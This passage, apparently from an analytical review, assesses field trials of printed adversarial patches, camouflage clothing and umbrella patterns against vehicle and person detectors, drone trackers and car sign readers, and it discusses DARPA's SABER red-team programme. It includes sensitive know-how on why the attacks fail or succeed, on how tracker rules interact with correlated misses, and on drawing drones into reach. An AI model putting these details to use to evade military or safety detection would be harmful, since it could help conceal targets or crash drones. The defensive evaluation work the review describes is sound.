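The digital test predicted the roof patch's effect in the street very well. The six outdoor ratios average 0.27, against the 0.29 implied by the digital test, and neither shade nor movement changed them much. The test also predicted that the strips would be the stronger attack, which was badly wrong. With both cars parked in the sun, the strips did worse than the roof patch each time, and they had little effect around the white car. This reversal is a good reason to distrust digital rankings, but it comes from only two cars, so it is weak evidence that roof patches are better in general.

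The car park results vary far more than the digital test suggested. The white car's ratio was 0.285 in the street and 0.746 in the car park, although it was parked in the sun both times. The patch, the camera, the height and the background all changed between the two places, so the extra 20 m may not be the cause. The patch worked best on the blue car, but that was the only car in the shade, and its score was visibly lower even without a patch. Du and colleagues report reductions of 25% to 85%, but the largest in their table is 80%.

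The number of cars the detector would miss depends on its threshold. In one published frame, two patched cars in the car park score 0.315 and 0.396, so the detector would miss both at a threshold of 0.5 and report both at 0.3.

### The missing random pattern

Du and colleagues filmed only optimised patches. A random pattern would also have been worth printing, because in their digital tests on the car park scene, a random pattern on the roof cut scores by 0.513, more than half the reduction from the optimised patch.

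That reduction implies a ratio of 0.487, and the optimised patch's three outdoor ratios in the car park average 0.488. A random sheet might also have done worse outdoors than in the image files, so this near-equality does not prove that optimisation contributed nothing, but the car park results are not good evidence that it helped. The street results are much stronger evidence, because the roof patch's ratios of 0.20 to 0.34 are far below the 0.71 implied for a random one. Filming a random print on each car as well would have settled the question for these two places.

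The trial also offers little support for the team's claims about satellites, because an A0 sheet covers only about four pixels by three at 30 cm per pixel, a typical resolution for satellite pictures used to train detectors. The team filmed outdoors only in sun and shade, so its warnings about weather and seasons come from the digital tests.

### RAND's trial in the California desert

Hartnett and colleagues used a drone to follow and film a Jeep Wrangler on a property in Kern County, California, with cabins, Joshua trees and loose dirt. Glare from the bright sun, dust from the wheels and trees that partly hid the Jeep made conditions hard for both the attack and the detector. The drone recorded 22 video sequences, some with patches in the scene and some without. It filmed mostly from 400 feet (122 m), but in some sequences it climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep.

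The researchers ran four versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. The first version was trained only on everyday photographs. They retrained the second on satellite pictures from the xView collection, the third on pictures taken from aircraft (COWC, which Du and colleagues also used), and the fourth on drone pictures of a military Humvee in the desert (OATML). They considered attacks by an opponent who knows the detector. They also ran all four versions on every patched scene, to cover attacks that would have to transfer from one detector to another.

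Their patches came from a published method by Lee and Kolter, which changes the pattern so as to increase the detector's total error. This includes errors in class, in objectness and in the position of the boxes. In image files, the result was usually a cluster of false boxes on the patch itself. Sometimes the detector also lost real objects nearby. These are the scores for the three retrained versions, each given as mAP followed by average recall, both averaged over several overlap requirements:

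| Test images | xView version | COWC version | OATML version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Large random patch | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Small optimised patch | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Large optimised patch | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The fall from 0.71 to 0.02 in the last column came mainly from the many false boxes the detector added. Recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still found nearly as many Humvees as before. Even if this patch had worked just as well outdoors, it would have hidden very few vehicles. The large patch against the COWC version did hide vehicles, lowering recall from 0.62 to 0.01, though a random patch of the same size lowered it to 0.38.

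For the main outdoor tests, the team printed two patches on matte paper, each four feet (1.2 m) square. They also tried smaller sheets and a fabric-like paper. They fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In the example frames, the roof patch produces no false boxes, and the detector still detects the Jeep, labeling it a truck or a "haul truck".

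Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch makes little sense on a vehicle meant to stay hidden, because false boxes on the roof would still reveal its position. They put it on the roof so that it would appear against many backgrounds. The patches on the ground were a more realistic test of a decoy, but they also failed.

### Where the effect disappeared

The researchers photographed the prints close up with a phone, and the xView version of the detector drew many false boxes on them. It drew none on a photograph of a white wall. Printing alone had therefore not destroyed the pattern, although a white wall is an easy comparison. This detector also made many false detections in the desert, so it might have drawn boxes on any colourful print. A photograph of a random print would have been a better control.

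They also pasted a patch digitally into a frame of the desert film, and it worked, so the unfamiliar scenery alone did not defeat it. But when they again used a phone to photograph the Jeep, with several prints attached, the false boxes did not appear. The drone's height therefore cannot fully explain why the prints failed.

In the most informative check, which was done digitally, the researchers took an image in which a pasted patch worked and shrank the patch to 89.5% of its size. The effect disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they resized only the image behind the patch.

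The change of size was much larger outdoors. Each pixel in the xView pictures covers 30 cm of ground, so the small patch, 160 pixels wide, had the scale of an object 48 m across. The print was 1.2 m across, a fortieth of that. The mismatch is smaller when measured in pixels, which are what the detector receives, but it is still severe, because a 1.2 m print seen from 122 m with a wide-angle lens spans only about 14 pixels instead of 160.

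Expectation over transformation is meant to handle such changes. The team's software supports it, but they used it for only one patch, and the only transformation was random resizing to between half and twice the original size. That patch did no better outdoors, which is unsurprising because the resizing covered widths of 80 to 320 pixels, and 14 pixels is far below that range. This result does not rule out that training on the right sizes would help.

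*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of camouflage clothing, provides some evidence that varying the target's size during optimisation would have helped RAND. Its pattern hid people from Faster R-CNN in 59% of digital tests when optimised without varying the person's size, and in 93% when optimised with that variation. The target and pattern differ from RAND's, but the gain is large enough to make scale a plausible main cause of RAND's result.

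### Why the two trials disagree

The trials differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome:

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the optimisation | Lower the cars' objectness scores | Increase all of the detector's errors |
| Pictures used to make the patch | The same street or car park | Public collections from other places |
| Size of the pattern in those pictures | Roughly the size of the print | Up to 40 times the size of the print |
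| Random changes during optimisation | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast, noise | None, except resizing for one patch |
| Height of the camera | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
| Sign of success | Lower average score | Visible false or missing boxes |
| Result | Scores 25% to 80% lower | No successful frame |

Matching size and scene probably matters most. Du and colleagues pasted their patches into training pictures at about the size the prints would have in the film, with random variation around that size. RAND's patches appeared at sizes they had not been designed for, and a size change of about a tenth was enough to defeat one. RAND's prints had about 1.5 times the area of an A0 sheet, but camera height has a larger effect. With the same camera, a sheet seen from 122 m covers about a quarter as many pixels as it would from 60 m, and about a ninth as many as from 40 m.

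The two teams also measured a patch's effect differently. A patch that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.67 counts as a 25% reduction in Du and colleagues' trial, but it would have gone unnoticed in RAND's because the box would still be there. Du and colleagues' weakest results and RAND's failures may therefore be closer than they seem.

RAND's detectors make its result harder to interpret. The version with no retraining scored an mAP of 0.00 on clean overhead pictures, and an attack cannot hide vehicles that the detector already misses. The xView version scored 0.05, against 0.22 for a baseline from the organisers of the xView competition and 0.28 for the winner. All the published example frames from the drone come from this version. Hartnett and colleagues spent one to eight hours of computing on each model, arguing that many real users will also adapt ready-made detectors with little computing.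 That may be true of some users, but a military buyer would hope for a better detector, and one that performs well on clean vehicles could be easier or harder to attack.

The trials support narrower conclusions than either team draws. An attacker who has the detector and pictures of the site can make a roof patch that substantially lowers scores from 40 m. Attackers should expect no effect from a printed patch designed for pictures at a different scale. RAND's statement that the attacks are "entirely ineffective" is too strong, and RAND concedes elsewhere in the same paper that better models or methods might change the result. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to film Du and colleagues' patches from 122 m, or make new ones for the desert at the right scale.

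Hartnett and colleagues argue that a printed pattern matters only if it does at least as well as the simple methods armies already have, such as ordinary camouflage and decoys. Neither trial team filmed a camouflage net or a plain tarpaulin for comparison.

### One set of film in two papers

Woo and Lee's 2026 paper repeats Du and colleagues' outdoor results for the roof patch and does not report a successful replication by a second team. Its abstract gives outdoor ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 for the patch, but the outdoor results are identical to the earlier paper's to the third decimal place in all eleven combinations of car, pattern, light and motion, and the caption credits that paper.

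The frame counts match too. Woo and Lee report 5,225 frames for the street and 2,126 for the car park. Du and colleagues recorded 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without in the street, 5,225 in total, and 1,084 with patches and 1,042 without in the car park, 2,126 in total. The heights, paper and car colours are also the same. Yet except in the caption, Woo and Lee describe the filming as if they had done it themselves.

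The digital part appears to be new, since its values differ slightly from the earlier ones and include measures that Du and colleagues did not report, so it supports the digital finding. The outdoor finding still comes from one team, one street and one car park. Treating the two papers as separate outdoor evidence would count the same few minutes of film twice.

### Frames are not trials

The 4,699 patched frames from the street are only 188 seconds of video at 25 frames per second. They cover eight combinations of car, pattern, light and motion, so each combination gets about 23 seconds, or 587 frames, if the footage is divided evenly.

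Consecutive frames show the same car with the same print in nearly the same light. If the patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next, so the second frame adds little information. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number in each group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two frames of the same group. It is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if they all give the same result. Nobody has published $\rho$ for this film. Assuming a value of 0.5,

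$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{4699}{1+586\times 0.5}\approx 16.$$

The 4,699 frames then carry as much information as 16 independent observations. That number would be about 79 if $\rho$ were 0.1 and about 9 if $\rho$ were 0.9. With many frames per group, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups divided by $\rho$, which is 8/0.5 = 16 here, so a faster camera would not help.

If a patch hid the car in half of the frames, 4,699 independent frames would estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but 16 observations would estimate it only to within about 25. Even 16 overstates the number of independent observations, because the eight groups share two cars, one street and one detector.

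The comparison film, shot without patches, is even shorter. Its 526 frames last 21 seconds, which is little time to record two cars in sun, in shade and on the move. Every ratio for the street depends on this film, so if the light or the angle happened to favour the detector, all of those ratios would be too low.

RAND's 22 sequences are a better unit of counting, since the drone and the Jeep took up new positions for each. Suppose that all 22 were independent and carried a patch, and that none succeeded. The highest true success rate $p$ still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^{22}=0.05$, so

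$$p = 1-0.05^{1/22} = 12.7\%.$$

A patch that worked in one sequence out of eight could therefore have failed in all 22 sequences by chance. But some of the sequences contained no patch, and Hartnett and colleagues do not say how many. If only 11 contained one, the upper limit on the success rate rises to 24%. The sequences also share one vehicle, one property and apparently one sunny day, so the true uncertainty is larger still.

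By the same formula, an attack would have to fail in 59 independent filmed passes in a row before a tester could conclude, at 95% confidence, that it succeeds in fewer than 5% of passes. For a limit of 10%, 29 passes would be enough. A pass counts as independent only if the crew first changes something that could affect the result, for example by removing and refitting the pattern, using another vehicle, or returning on another day.

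### Photographs and observers on the ground

Photographs are easier to collect from the ground than from the air. *DisPatch* used 873 photographs of printed patches from the APRICOT collection, which lets anyone test a new detector on real printed patches without printing or photographing anything. However, those patches were not optimised against the new detector, and the test counts false detections on the patch rather than vehicles hidden from the detector.

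Military researchers have also tested ordinary camouflage at more realistic distances. In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues (2025) had 23 students look for six objects on a Czech training range. The objects included a mortar in the open, a mortar covered with grass, a vehicle under a net, and two decoy mortars, one made from a plastic tube and one from logs. These five stood about 180 to 360 m away. The students began with the naked eye and then used binoculars, thermal sights, a small drone and other equipment, for up to three minutes each.

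People made all the detections. The drone's operator flew it by hand, and no software processed its pictures. The trial therefore provides no evidence about how well an object detector would have performed or about adversarial patterns.

Its results for people are also hard to use. In the main table, the naked eye has the highest detection rate, at 92%, followed by a device that combines a daylight telescope with a thermal camera at 88%, the thermal sight at 70% and the drone at 65%. Yet the conclusion lists the combined device and the thermal sight as the most effective. The order of use complicates any comparison, because every student started with the naked eye and many used the drone last, after they had already searched the area several times.

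Each kind of camouflage also appeared on a different object at a different distance. If the students missed the grass-covered mortar at 310 m more often than the open one at 250 m, the cause could be the grass, the distance or the surroundings. Showing 23 people the same grass-covered mortar also tests only one mortar, much as 587 frames of a parked car test only one car.

A decoy is meant to draw attention away from the real mortar, so it fails if nobody notices it. Vitoul and colleagues nevertheless credit decoys with high "concealment effectiveness" because observers often did not detect them. A useful test would record separately whether observers overlooked the decoy, recognised it as false or took it for a weapon.

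Parts of the design are still better than in the two patch trials. The observers did not know where the objects were or how the crew had camouflaged them. The researchers counted false alarms separately from misses, recorded how confident each observer was, and included an uncovered mortar as a baseline. If they had also run a detector on the drone's video, they could have compared people and software on the same targets that day. The trial took place in clear weather in February, and summer vegetation might change the results for both observers and detectors.

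### Belgian and German defence research

Belgium's Royal Military Academy has a project called AI-Resistant Camouflage, which runs from 2023 to 2027 with a budget of €0.4 million. The first phase concerns stationary targets and is planned to include field tests of printed patterns in varying light. Later phases are to cover moving targets and thermal cameras. The project's page reports no field results.

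The Academy justifies the project with a photograph from April 2022, when the Belgian armed forces presented their new camouflage clothing. A YOLOv5 detector found the soldiers in it with about the same confidence as it found the defence minister. The picture shows that a camouflage pattern alone does not stop a detector from recognising a person in plain view, but it is a poor test of the clothing, which is meant to work at a distance and against vegetation.

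One publication from the project is Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, written with researchers from the Netherlands and Germany's Fraunhofer institute of optronics. They optimised patches with simulated creases, so that the pattern might still work on clothing, and pasted them into photographs. They tested the patches on classifiers that decide whether a picture contains a person. The classifiers missed the person in 40% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the model.

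Those rates are weak evidence of how well the patches would work for a soldier outdoors. The patches filled 30% to 60% of the picture and could be placed anywhere in it, so they must often have covered much of the person. A real soldier would need to carry something larger than himself to have the same effect. Fraunhofer's researchers also left physical tests of their Voronoi camouflage for later. The published evidence in both cases is digital, although armed forces may have run unpublished field trials.

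### Printed clothing filmed from a drone

Yan and colleagues, most of them at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, tested their pattern outdoors. They optimised it on a 3D model of a person in many poses, with colours close to those of military camouflage. They printed it on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and used a drone to film one person wearing them in different poses, from different viewpoints and distances. They ran five detectors on the video and measured the share of frames in which each one missed the person.

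The paper concludes that the clothing remains effective in real surroundings. The outdoor success rates appear only in a chart, and the text gives neither the drone's height nor its distance. It also does not mention filming the same person in ordinary clothes, so readers cannot tell how many misses the pattern caused. The success rate counts frames of a single person, so the effective sample is again much smaller than the number of frames.

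There is also less reason to expect the pattern to work from steep angles, because the virtual camera was only 2° to 18° above the horizontal during optimisation. A drone flying at 30 m looks down at a person at 2° from about 860 m away, and at 18° from almost 100 m. At closer range, it looks down more steeply than the virtual camera ever did. A drone directly overhead sees mostly the person's head and shoulders, and a printed shirt and trousers cover little of that view.

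The digital results suggest that a pattern's success depends heavily on which detector the opponent uses. The pattern optimised against Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector in 93% of tests, from YOLOv9 in 56% and from YOLOv3 in 40%. A second pattern, optimised against YOLOv8, succeeded against YOLOv9 in only 14%. The printed clothes carried the first pattern, so the outdoor test of the other detectors also shows how well that pattern works against detectors it was not optimised for.

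Yan and colleagues want the clothing to deceive people as well as software. They measured how closely its colours matched the background, and the match improved from 64% to 75% when they optimised for it. Their study used detectors but no human observers, and the Czech trial, which did use observers, had no detector. A soldier would need to know both results, because a drone's operator may still notice a pattern that defeats its software.

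### How few public pictures show military vehicles

Du and colleagues used ordinary cars, and RAND used a civilian Jeep, so neither trial shows how a patch would perform on a tank. A car's roof is a flat panel, but a tank's has a turret, hatches and stowed equipment, so a sheet of paper would not stay flat on it. A rotating turret would also change the pattern's position relative to the hull.

Public training data for military vehicles is also scarce. For *AutoDetect*, a study of tampered training data, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch institute TNO had to assemble images from online sources. Their dataset has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. COCO, by comparison, has 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects.

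The TNO collection is also easy for detectors. Those trained on it reached an F1 score of 94% to 95% on clean test images, but Liezenga and colleagues warn that its vehicles appear relatively large in the images. Such a score is little evidence that a detector would find a truck that spans 20 pixels in a drone's video. RAND had faced the same shortage in an earlier project. Its researchers took most of their pictures from a video game and rented a Humvee to photograph in the desert. The best of the four detectors in the Jeep trial was later trained on those Humvee photographs.

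Because of this scarcity, independent researchers have to attack detectors that differ from the ones armies field, so their success rates could be higher or lower than they would be against a military system. An opponent without access to the real detector must likewise optimise his pattern against a substitute trained on whatever pictures he can find. Armies hold far more footage of their own vehicles than the public does. A buyer with access to that footage and to the detector on offer could use one vehicle, three prints and a few days of flying to run a more relevant trial than any of these.

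## Tests of the whole system rather than single frames

A drone or weapon rarely acts on a single frame from its detector. Tracking software links detections over time, other sensors may pick up what the camera misses, and an operator may be watching the picture. A pattern that hides a truck in most frames can therefore fail to protect it. A small error repeated in every frame can also steer a drone off course. Testers have to run the complete system and count the outcomes to learn what effect an attack has. Few have done so, and most of the published whole-system tests used cars and consumer drones.

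### From missed frames to lost targets

A tracker keeps a record, called a track, of each object that the detector reports. To avoid reacting to every stray box, it may confirm a track only after several detections. Suppose that it needs at least 3 detections in 10 frames. If the detector finds the target with probability $p$ in each frame, independently of the other frames, the tracker confirms it with probability

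$$P(\text{confirm})=\sum_{i=3}^{10}\binom{10}{i}p^i(1-p)^{10-i}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9 without a pattern, confirmation is almost certain. A pattern that cuts $p$ to 0.3 removes two thirds of the detections, but the tracker still confirms the target 62% of the time.

That result depends on independent misses. Suppose instead that the pattern defeats the detector in every frame of 70% of the ten-frame windows and in no frame of the others. The average detection rate is still 0.3, but the tracker now confirms the target only 30% of the time. The table adds a case between these extremes, in which the detection rate varies from window to window and two frames of the same window have a correlation of 0.5 (a beta-binomial distribution):

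| Detections needed in 10 frames | No pattern | Pattern, independent misses | Pattern, correlation 0.5 | Pattern, all frames or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 99.9% | 62% | 42% | 30% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 15% | 30% | 30% |

Correlation between frames helps the attacker when the tracker needs 3 detections in 10 frames but hurts the attacker when it needs 5, because independent detections at a rate of 0.3 seldom add up to 5. Correlation also matters more the longer the camera watches. At 30 frames per second, one second contains three separate 10-frame windows. If misses are independent, a tracker using the 3-in-10 rule confirms the target in at least one of those windows 94% of the time. If the pattern works for the whole second or not at all, the figure stays at 30%.

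Misses caused by a fixed pattern tend to occur in consecutive frames because, as in the outdoor trials, those frames show almost the same view. A drone circling its target will leave a view that causes misses sooner than a hovering drone will.

Once a tracker has confirmed a track, it keeps the track through short gaps in detection. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, put the usual limit at about three seconds. To make a drone lose a truck it is already following, a pattern must therefore cause an unbroken run of misses longer than the tracker's limit. An average detection rate does not show how long such runs last, so testers need to record their length separately.

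The same 3-in-10 rule also filters out random false detections. If the detector reports a false object at one spot in 2% of frames, independently from frame to frame, the rule confirms it in fewer than one window in a thousand. But if a decoy triggers a false detection at the same spot in 30% of frames, the rule confirms it in 62% of windows.

### Other sensors, movement and the operator

A second sensor may help a great deal or not at all, depending on how the software combines the two. Suppose a pattern on a truck cuts the camera's detection rate to 0.3, a thermal camera still detects the truck at a rate of 0.9, and the two sensors' misses are independent. If either sensor is enough, the system detects the truck with probability $1-0.7\times0.1=0.93$. If both must agree, the probability is $0.3\times0.9=0.27$. Requiring agreement works better against decoys, because a printed decoy that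 fools only the camera can then no longer fool the whole system, as it would if either sensor were enough.

There is little evidence about single patterns that defeat several sensors. An ink pattern does not normally produce a matching heat pattern, and van Lier and colleagues' digital overlay for visible light had hardly any effect on infrared images. An attacker can also use an object's shape, which affects lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, a 2021 paper on self-driving cars, covers physical attacks on systems that combine cameras and lidar. The full-size trials by Du, Hartnett, Yan and their colleagues all used ordinary cameras, so they provide no evidence about a drone that also has a thermal camera.

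The system can also use movement to detect a truck driving along a road without recognising it as a truck, but this doesn't work when the truck is parked. Reifschneider's closing-speed check similarly flagged boats regardless of how the camera system classified them.

An operator can also undo part of an attack. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of target-tracking drones, points out that when the software loses its target, the operator can select it again. This works only if the operator already knows where the target is. An analyst who relies on the detector to search a large area may never look at a place where it reports nothing.

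### Published attacks on commercial sign readers

Many new cars have a camera that reads traffic signs and shows them on the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), however, evaluated three attacks on four detectors together with the tracking, planning and control that follow detection, and concluded that limitations in the attacks' design kept them from reliably affecting the whole vehicle.

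Wang and colleagues then tested production cars. They reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They optimised each attack against two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and drove four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years towards the altered signs. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. They tested each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

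The cars displayed every unaltered sign. The attacks worked in 2 of the 30 combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. In the original papers, the average success rate against unfamiliar models was 51.6%. The comparison is rough because the older figures are based on frames or short stretches of road, and the new one is based on whole approaches. Each combination also had only three runs. At 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%.

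One possible explanation is that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To defeat such a car, a hiding attack must work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Let $f_i$ be the share of frames in which the attack works in distance range $i$, $n$ the number of ranges, and $m$ the number of separate chances the car has to memorise the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate the success of the two kinds of attack as

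$$\text{hiding}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n},\qquad \text{fake sign}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}.$$

If an attack works in half of the frames at every distance and the car has five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign 97%. Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors against the models for which they were designed, and applied the formula:

| Attack | Frames with the sign hidden, average over 0–30 m | The same, in the worst 5 m range | Estimated success against a car with memory |
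|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The last column averages over several speeds and over memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second. Wang and colleagues tested no display time shorter than one second, so the shorter memorising times are assumptions, and they make hiding look harder. The formula also treats the chances as independent. If an attack tends to work for a whole approach or not at all, its real success rate would be higher than the formula gives.

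Even allowing for both problems, RP2 performs poorly. It hid the sign in only about 25% of frames over the last 15 m. A car at 30 mph takes just over a second to cover that distance, which was long enough for the cars in the test to memorise a sign.

Memory alone cannot explain the result, because the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while the only car that the attacks fooled had it. The patterns may not have transferred to the cars' detectors. The low test speed also favoured the cars. At 5 mph they took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 m approach, which would have taken less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so they had many more chances to detect the sign. The test is good evidence that these attacks seldom carry over to production cars, but it does not show why.

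A parked truck is much like a traffic sign in this respect. If a drone stores the location of one good detection, the truck's pattern has to work from the moment the drone could first detect the truck. The stored location becomes useless once the truck drives off.

### Pulling a drone towards its target

Xie and colleagues attacked drones that follow a person. The operator selects the person once, and a tracking model draws a box around that person in each new frame. The drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. Xie and colleagues printed an umbrella pattern that makes the model draw the box around only a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away.

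An object's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance. If the model reports a box that is a fraction $s$ of the person's true width in the picture, a drone that started at distance $d_0$ therefore settles at

$$d=s\,d_0.$$

Halving the box brings a drone from 12 m to 6 m. The box has to shrink to about 4% of the true width to bring the drone to 0.5 m, where the person can hit it with the umbrella. Xie and colleagues therefore designed nested patterns, which give the model a smaller and smaller region to lock onto as the drone approaches.

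They first tested patterns against models they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the box had regained its original size. The runs started from seven distances between 6 and 12 m. The two nested patterns brought the drone to within 0.5 m every time, while the four patterns without nesting never did. All six always brought it within 9 m, the range of a net gun, but that result means little because some runs began inside 9 m. Carrying the drone left out wind, momentum and any automatic obstacle avoidance.

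Next they flew three commercial drones without knowing how their tracking models worked, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

These are real failures of complete products, but eight crashes in ten flights are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Only one of the umbrellas worked. Its pattern has no nesting and resembles a standing person. In digital tests on unfamiliar models, that pattern had averaged 18% on a strict frame-by-frame measure, so a buyer who had seen only that score would have underestimated the danger. For the traffic signs, the frame-level scores mostly overstated the danger.

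The published flights did not test a plain umbrella or one with an ordinary picture of a person, which is a serious gap. In digital tests against the model the successful pattern was made for, patterns of its type scored 42%, and a printed photograph of the person being followed scored 46%. The commercial drones may simply have misidentified a small picture of a person as their target. If so, an attacker would not need to optimise a pattern or know anything about the model.

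Xie and colleagues also tested their patterns on recorded video against software that looks for implausible tracks. One such check, PercepGuard, raised an alarm for 61% of the ordinary attacks but 3% of those optimised to evade it. Another, VOGUES, compares the tracker's output with a separate detector and with the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 89% to 52%, and a plain umbrella set it off 66% of the time. A manufacturer who offers such a check should therefore show how it performs against an attacker who knows about it, and how often harmless objects trigger it.

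Xie and colleagues designed the attack for drones within 20 m and tested it only at close range, so their results do not show whether a printed pattern could pull in a surveillance drone from hundreds of metres away.

### Tracing a result to its cause

A system test shows whether the pattern changed what the drone or vehicle did, which frame scores cannot show, but its result is harder to explain. If a drone finds a patterned truck, the print may have been too small, the detector may have resisted the pattern, the tracker may have followed the truck through frames the detector missed, or the thermal camera may have picked up the engine's heat. A buyer needs to know which, because that cause may be absent next time. A software update may change the detector, or the engine may be cold.

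Runs are also harder to compare than in an image-insertion test. A drone that reacts to the pattern in flight takes a different path and records different frames from then on, so the tester can compare only whole missions, each of which provides little information. If 6 of 20 missions fail without the pattern and 12 of 20 fail with it, the failure rate has doubled, but the difference is still not significant at the usual 95% level.

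Testers can explain much of a whole-system result by recording what happens at each stage. Wang and colleagues could see only the dashboard, but Xie and colleagues filmed the DJI controller's screen during an attack. The tracking box had locked onto part of the umbrella while the drone flew forwards at 5 m/s and descended at 2.5 m/s, so the shrunken box clearly caused this movement. They had no such recording for the two drones that crashed, and could only suspect that these lack a check that the DJI Mini has.

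A military buyer can ask for more data, including the raw frames, the detector's scores, the state of each track, the output of every sensor and the operator's actions. Engineers can then rerun the recording with the tracker or one sensor switched off to find which stage stopped the attack or let it through. The replay cannot show what the drone would have recorded if it had flown differently.

### DARPA's SABER programme

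DARPA set up SABER because nobody was testing fielded military systems in this way or had demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks achieve in practice. That is reasonable for tests in which the attacker controls every pixel, but it does not always hold. RP2 transferred to unfamiliar models in only 19% of its original tests, yet one version succeeded in all three runs against one of the cars Wang and colleagues tested.

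The programme manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented plans for two exercises:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar, vegetation index | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Mission | Drive across terrain to a goal | Reconnaissance or strike |
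| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Months of the programme | 5–13 | 14–22 |

The drone exercise is closer to hiding a truck from a detector. In the first exercise, the red team will mainly try to disrupt the software the vehicle uses to map and classify terrain, so a slower vehicle would be little evidence about object detection. The red team may use printed patterns, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare, separately or together, but only to affect the AI, so taking over the steering directly does not count.

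According to the call for proposals, the red team gets no passwords, back doors or model parameters in advance. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA adds that it will try out white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. It does not define "hidden-box", which presumably means that the attackers cannot query the model. Testing one system at several levels of access would be valuable because it would show how much an opponent gains from capturing a drone. DARPA also tells bidders to consider effects on several sensors and on the decisions of a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can step in.

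Each exercise consists of four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses existing tools to set a baseline. DARPA then scores its progress with

$$ARTE=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C},$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. $P$ is thus the mission-level counterpart of the normalised detection rate. DARPA expects ARTE to rise 40% above the baseline by the ninth month.

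The red team could reach that target without doing any more damage. If the weights are equal, $P$ is 0.8, and $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5, cutting $T$ and $C$ to about 0.24 raises ARTE by 40% without changing $P$. Cheaper and faster attacks matter in war, but a buyer who wants to know how well the system withstands attack needs $P$ reported separately, along with the number of missions used to estimate it.

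DARPA has published no results from either exercise as of early October 2026. It had planned to start the programme in November 2025, so even on the original schedule the first exercise would run until November 2026. The programme may be running late, since Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for SABER, announced its two-year, $4 million contract only in May 2026. Participants need a security clearance and must get DARPA's approval before they publish anything, so the results may remain secret even after the exercises end.

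## Paint, decoys and mannequins observed in war

Soldiers in Ukraine use paint, tyres, mannequins and dummy weapons against drones. Photographs show what they built or painted, but outsiders usually have to infer why. There is even less evidence that an object detector made a mistake.

### Tyres and painted trucks

In August 2023, pictures began to show Russian bombers and strike aircraft with old tyres on their wings. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* says the outlet was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that match the camera's view to a stored picture. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called a plane with tyres on its wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising. The article treats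 this remark as confirmation.

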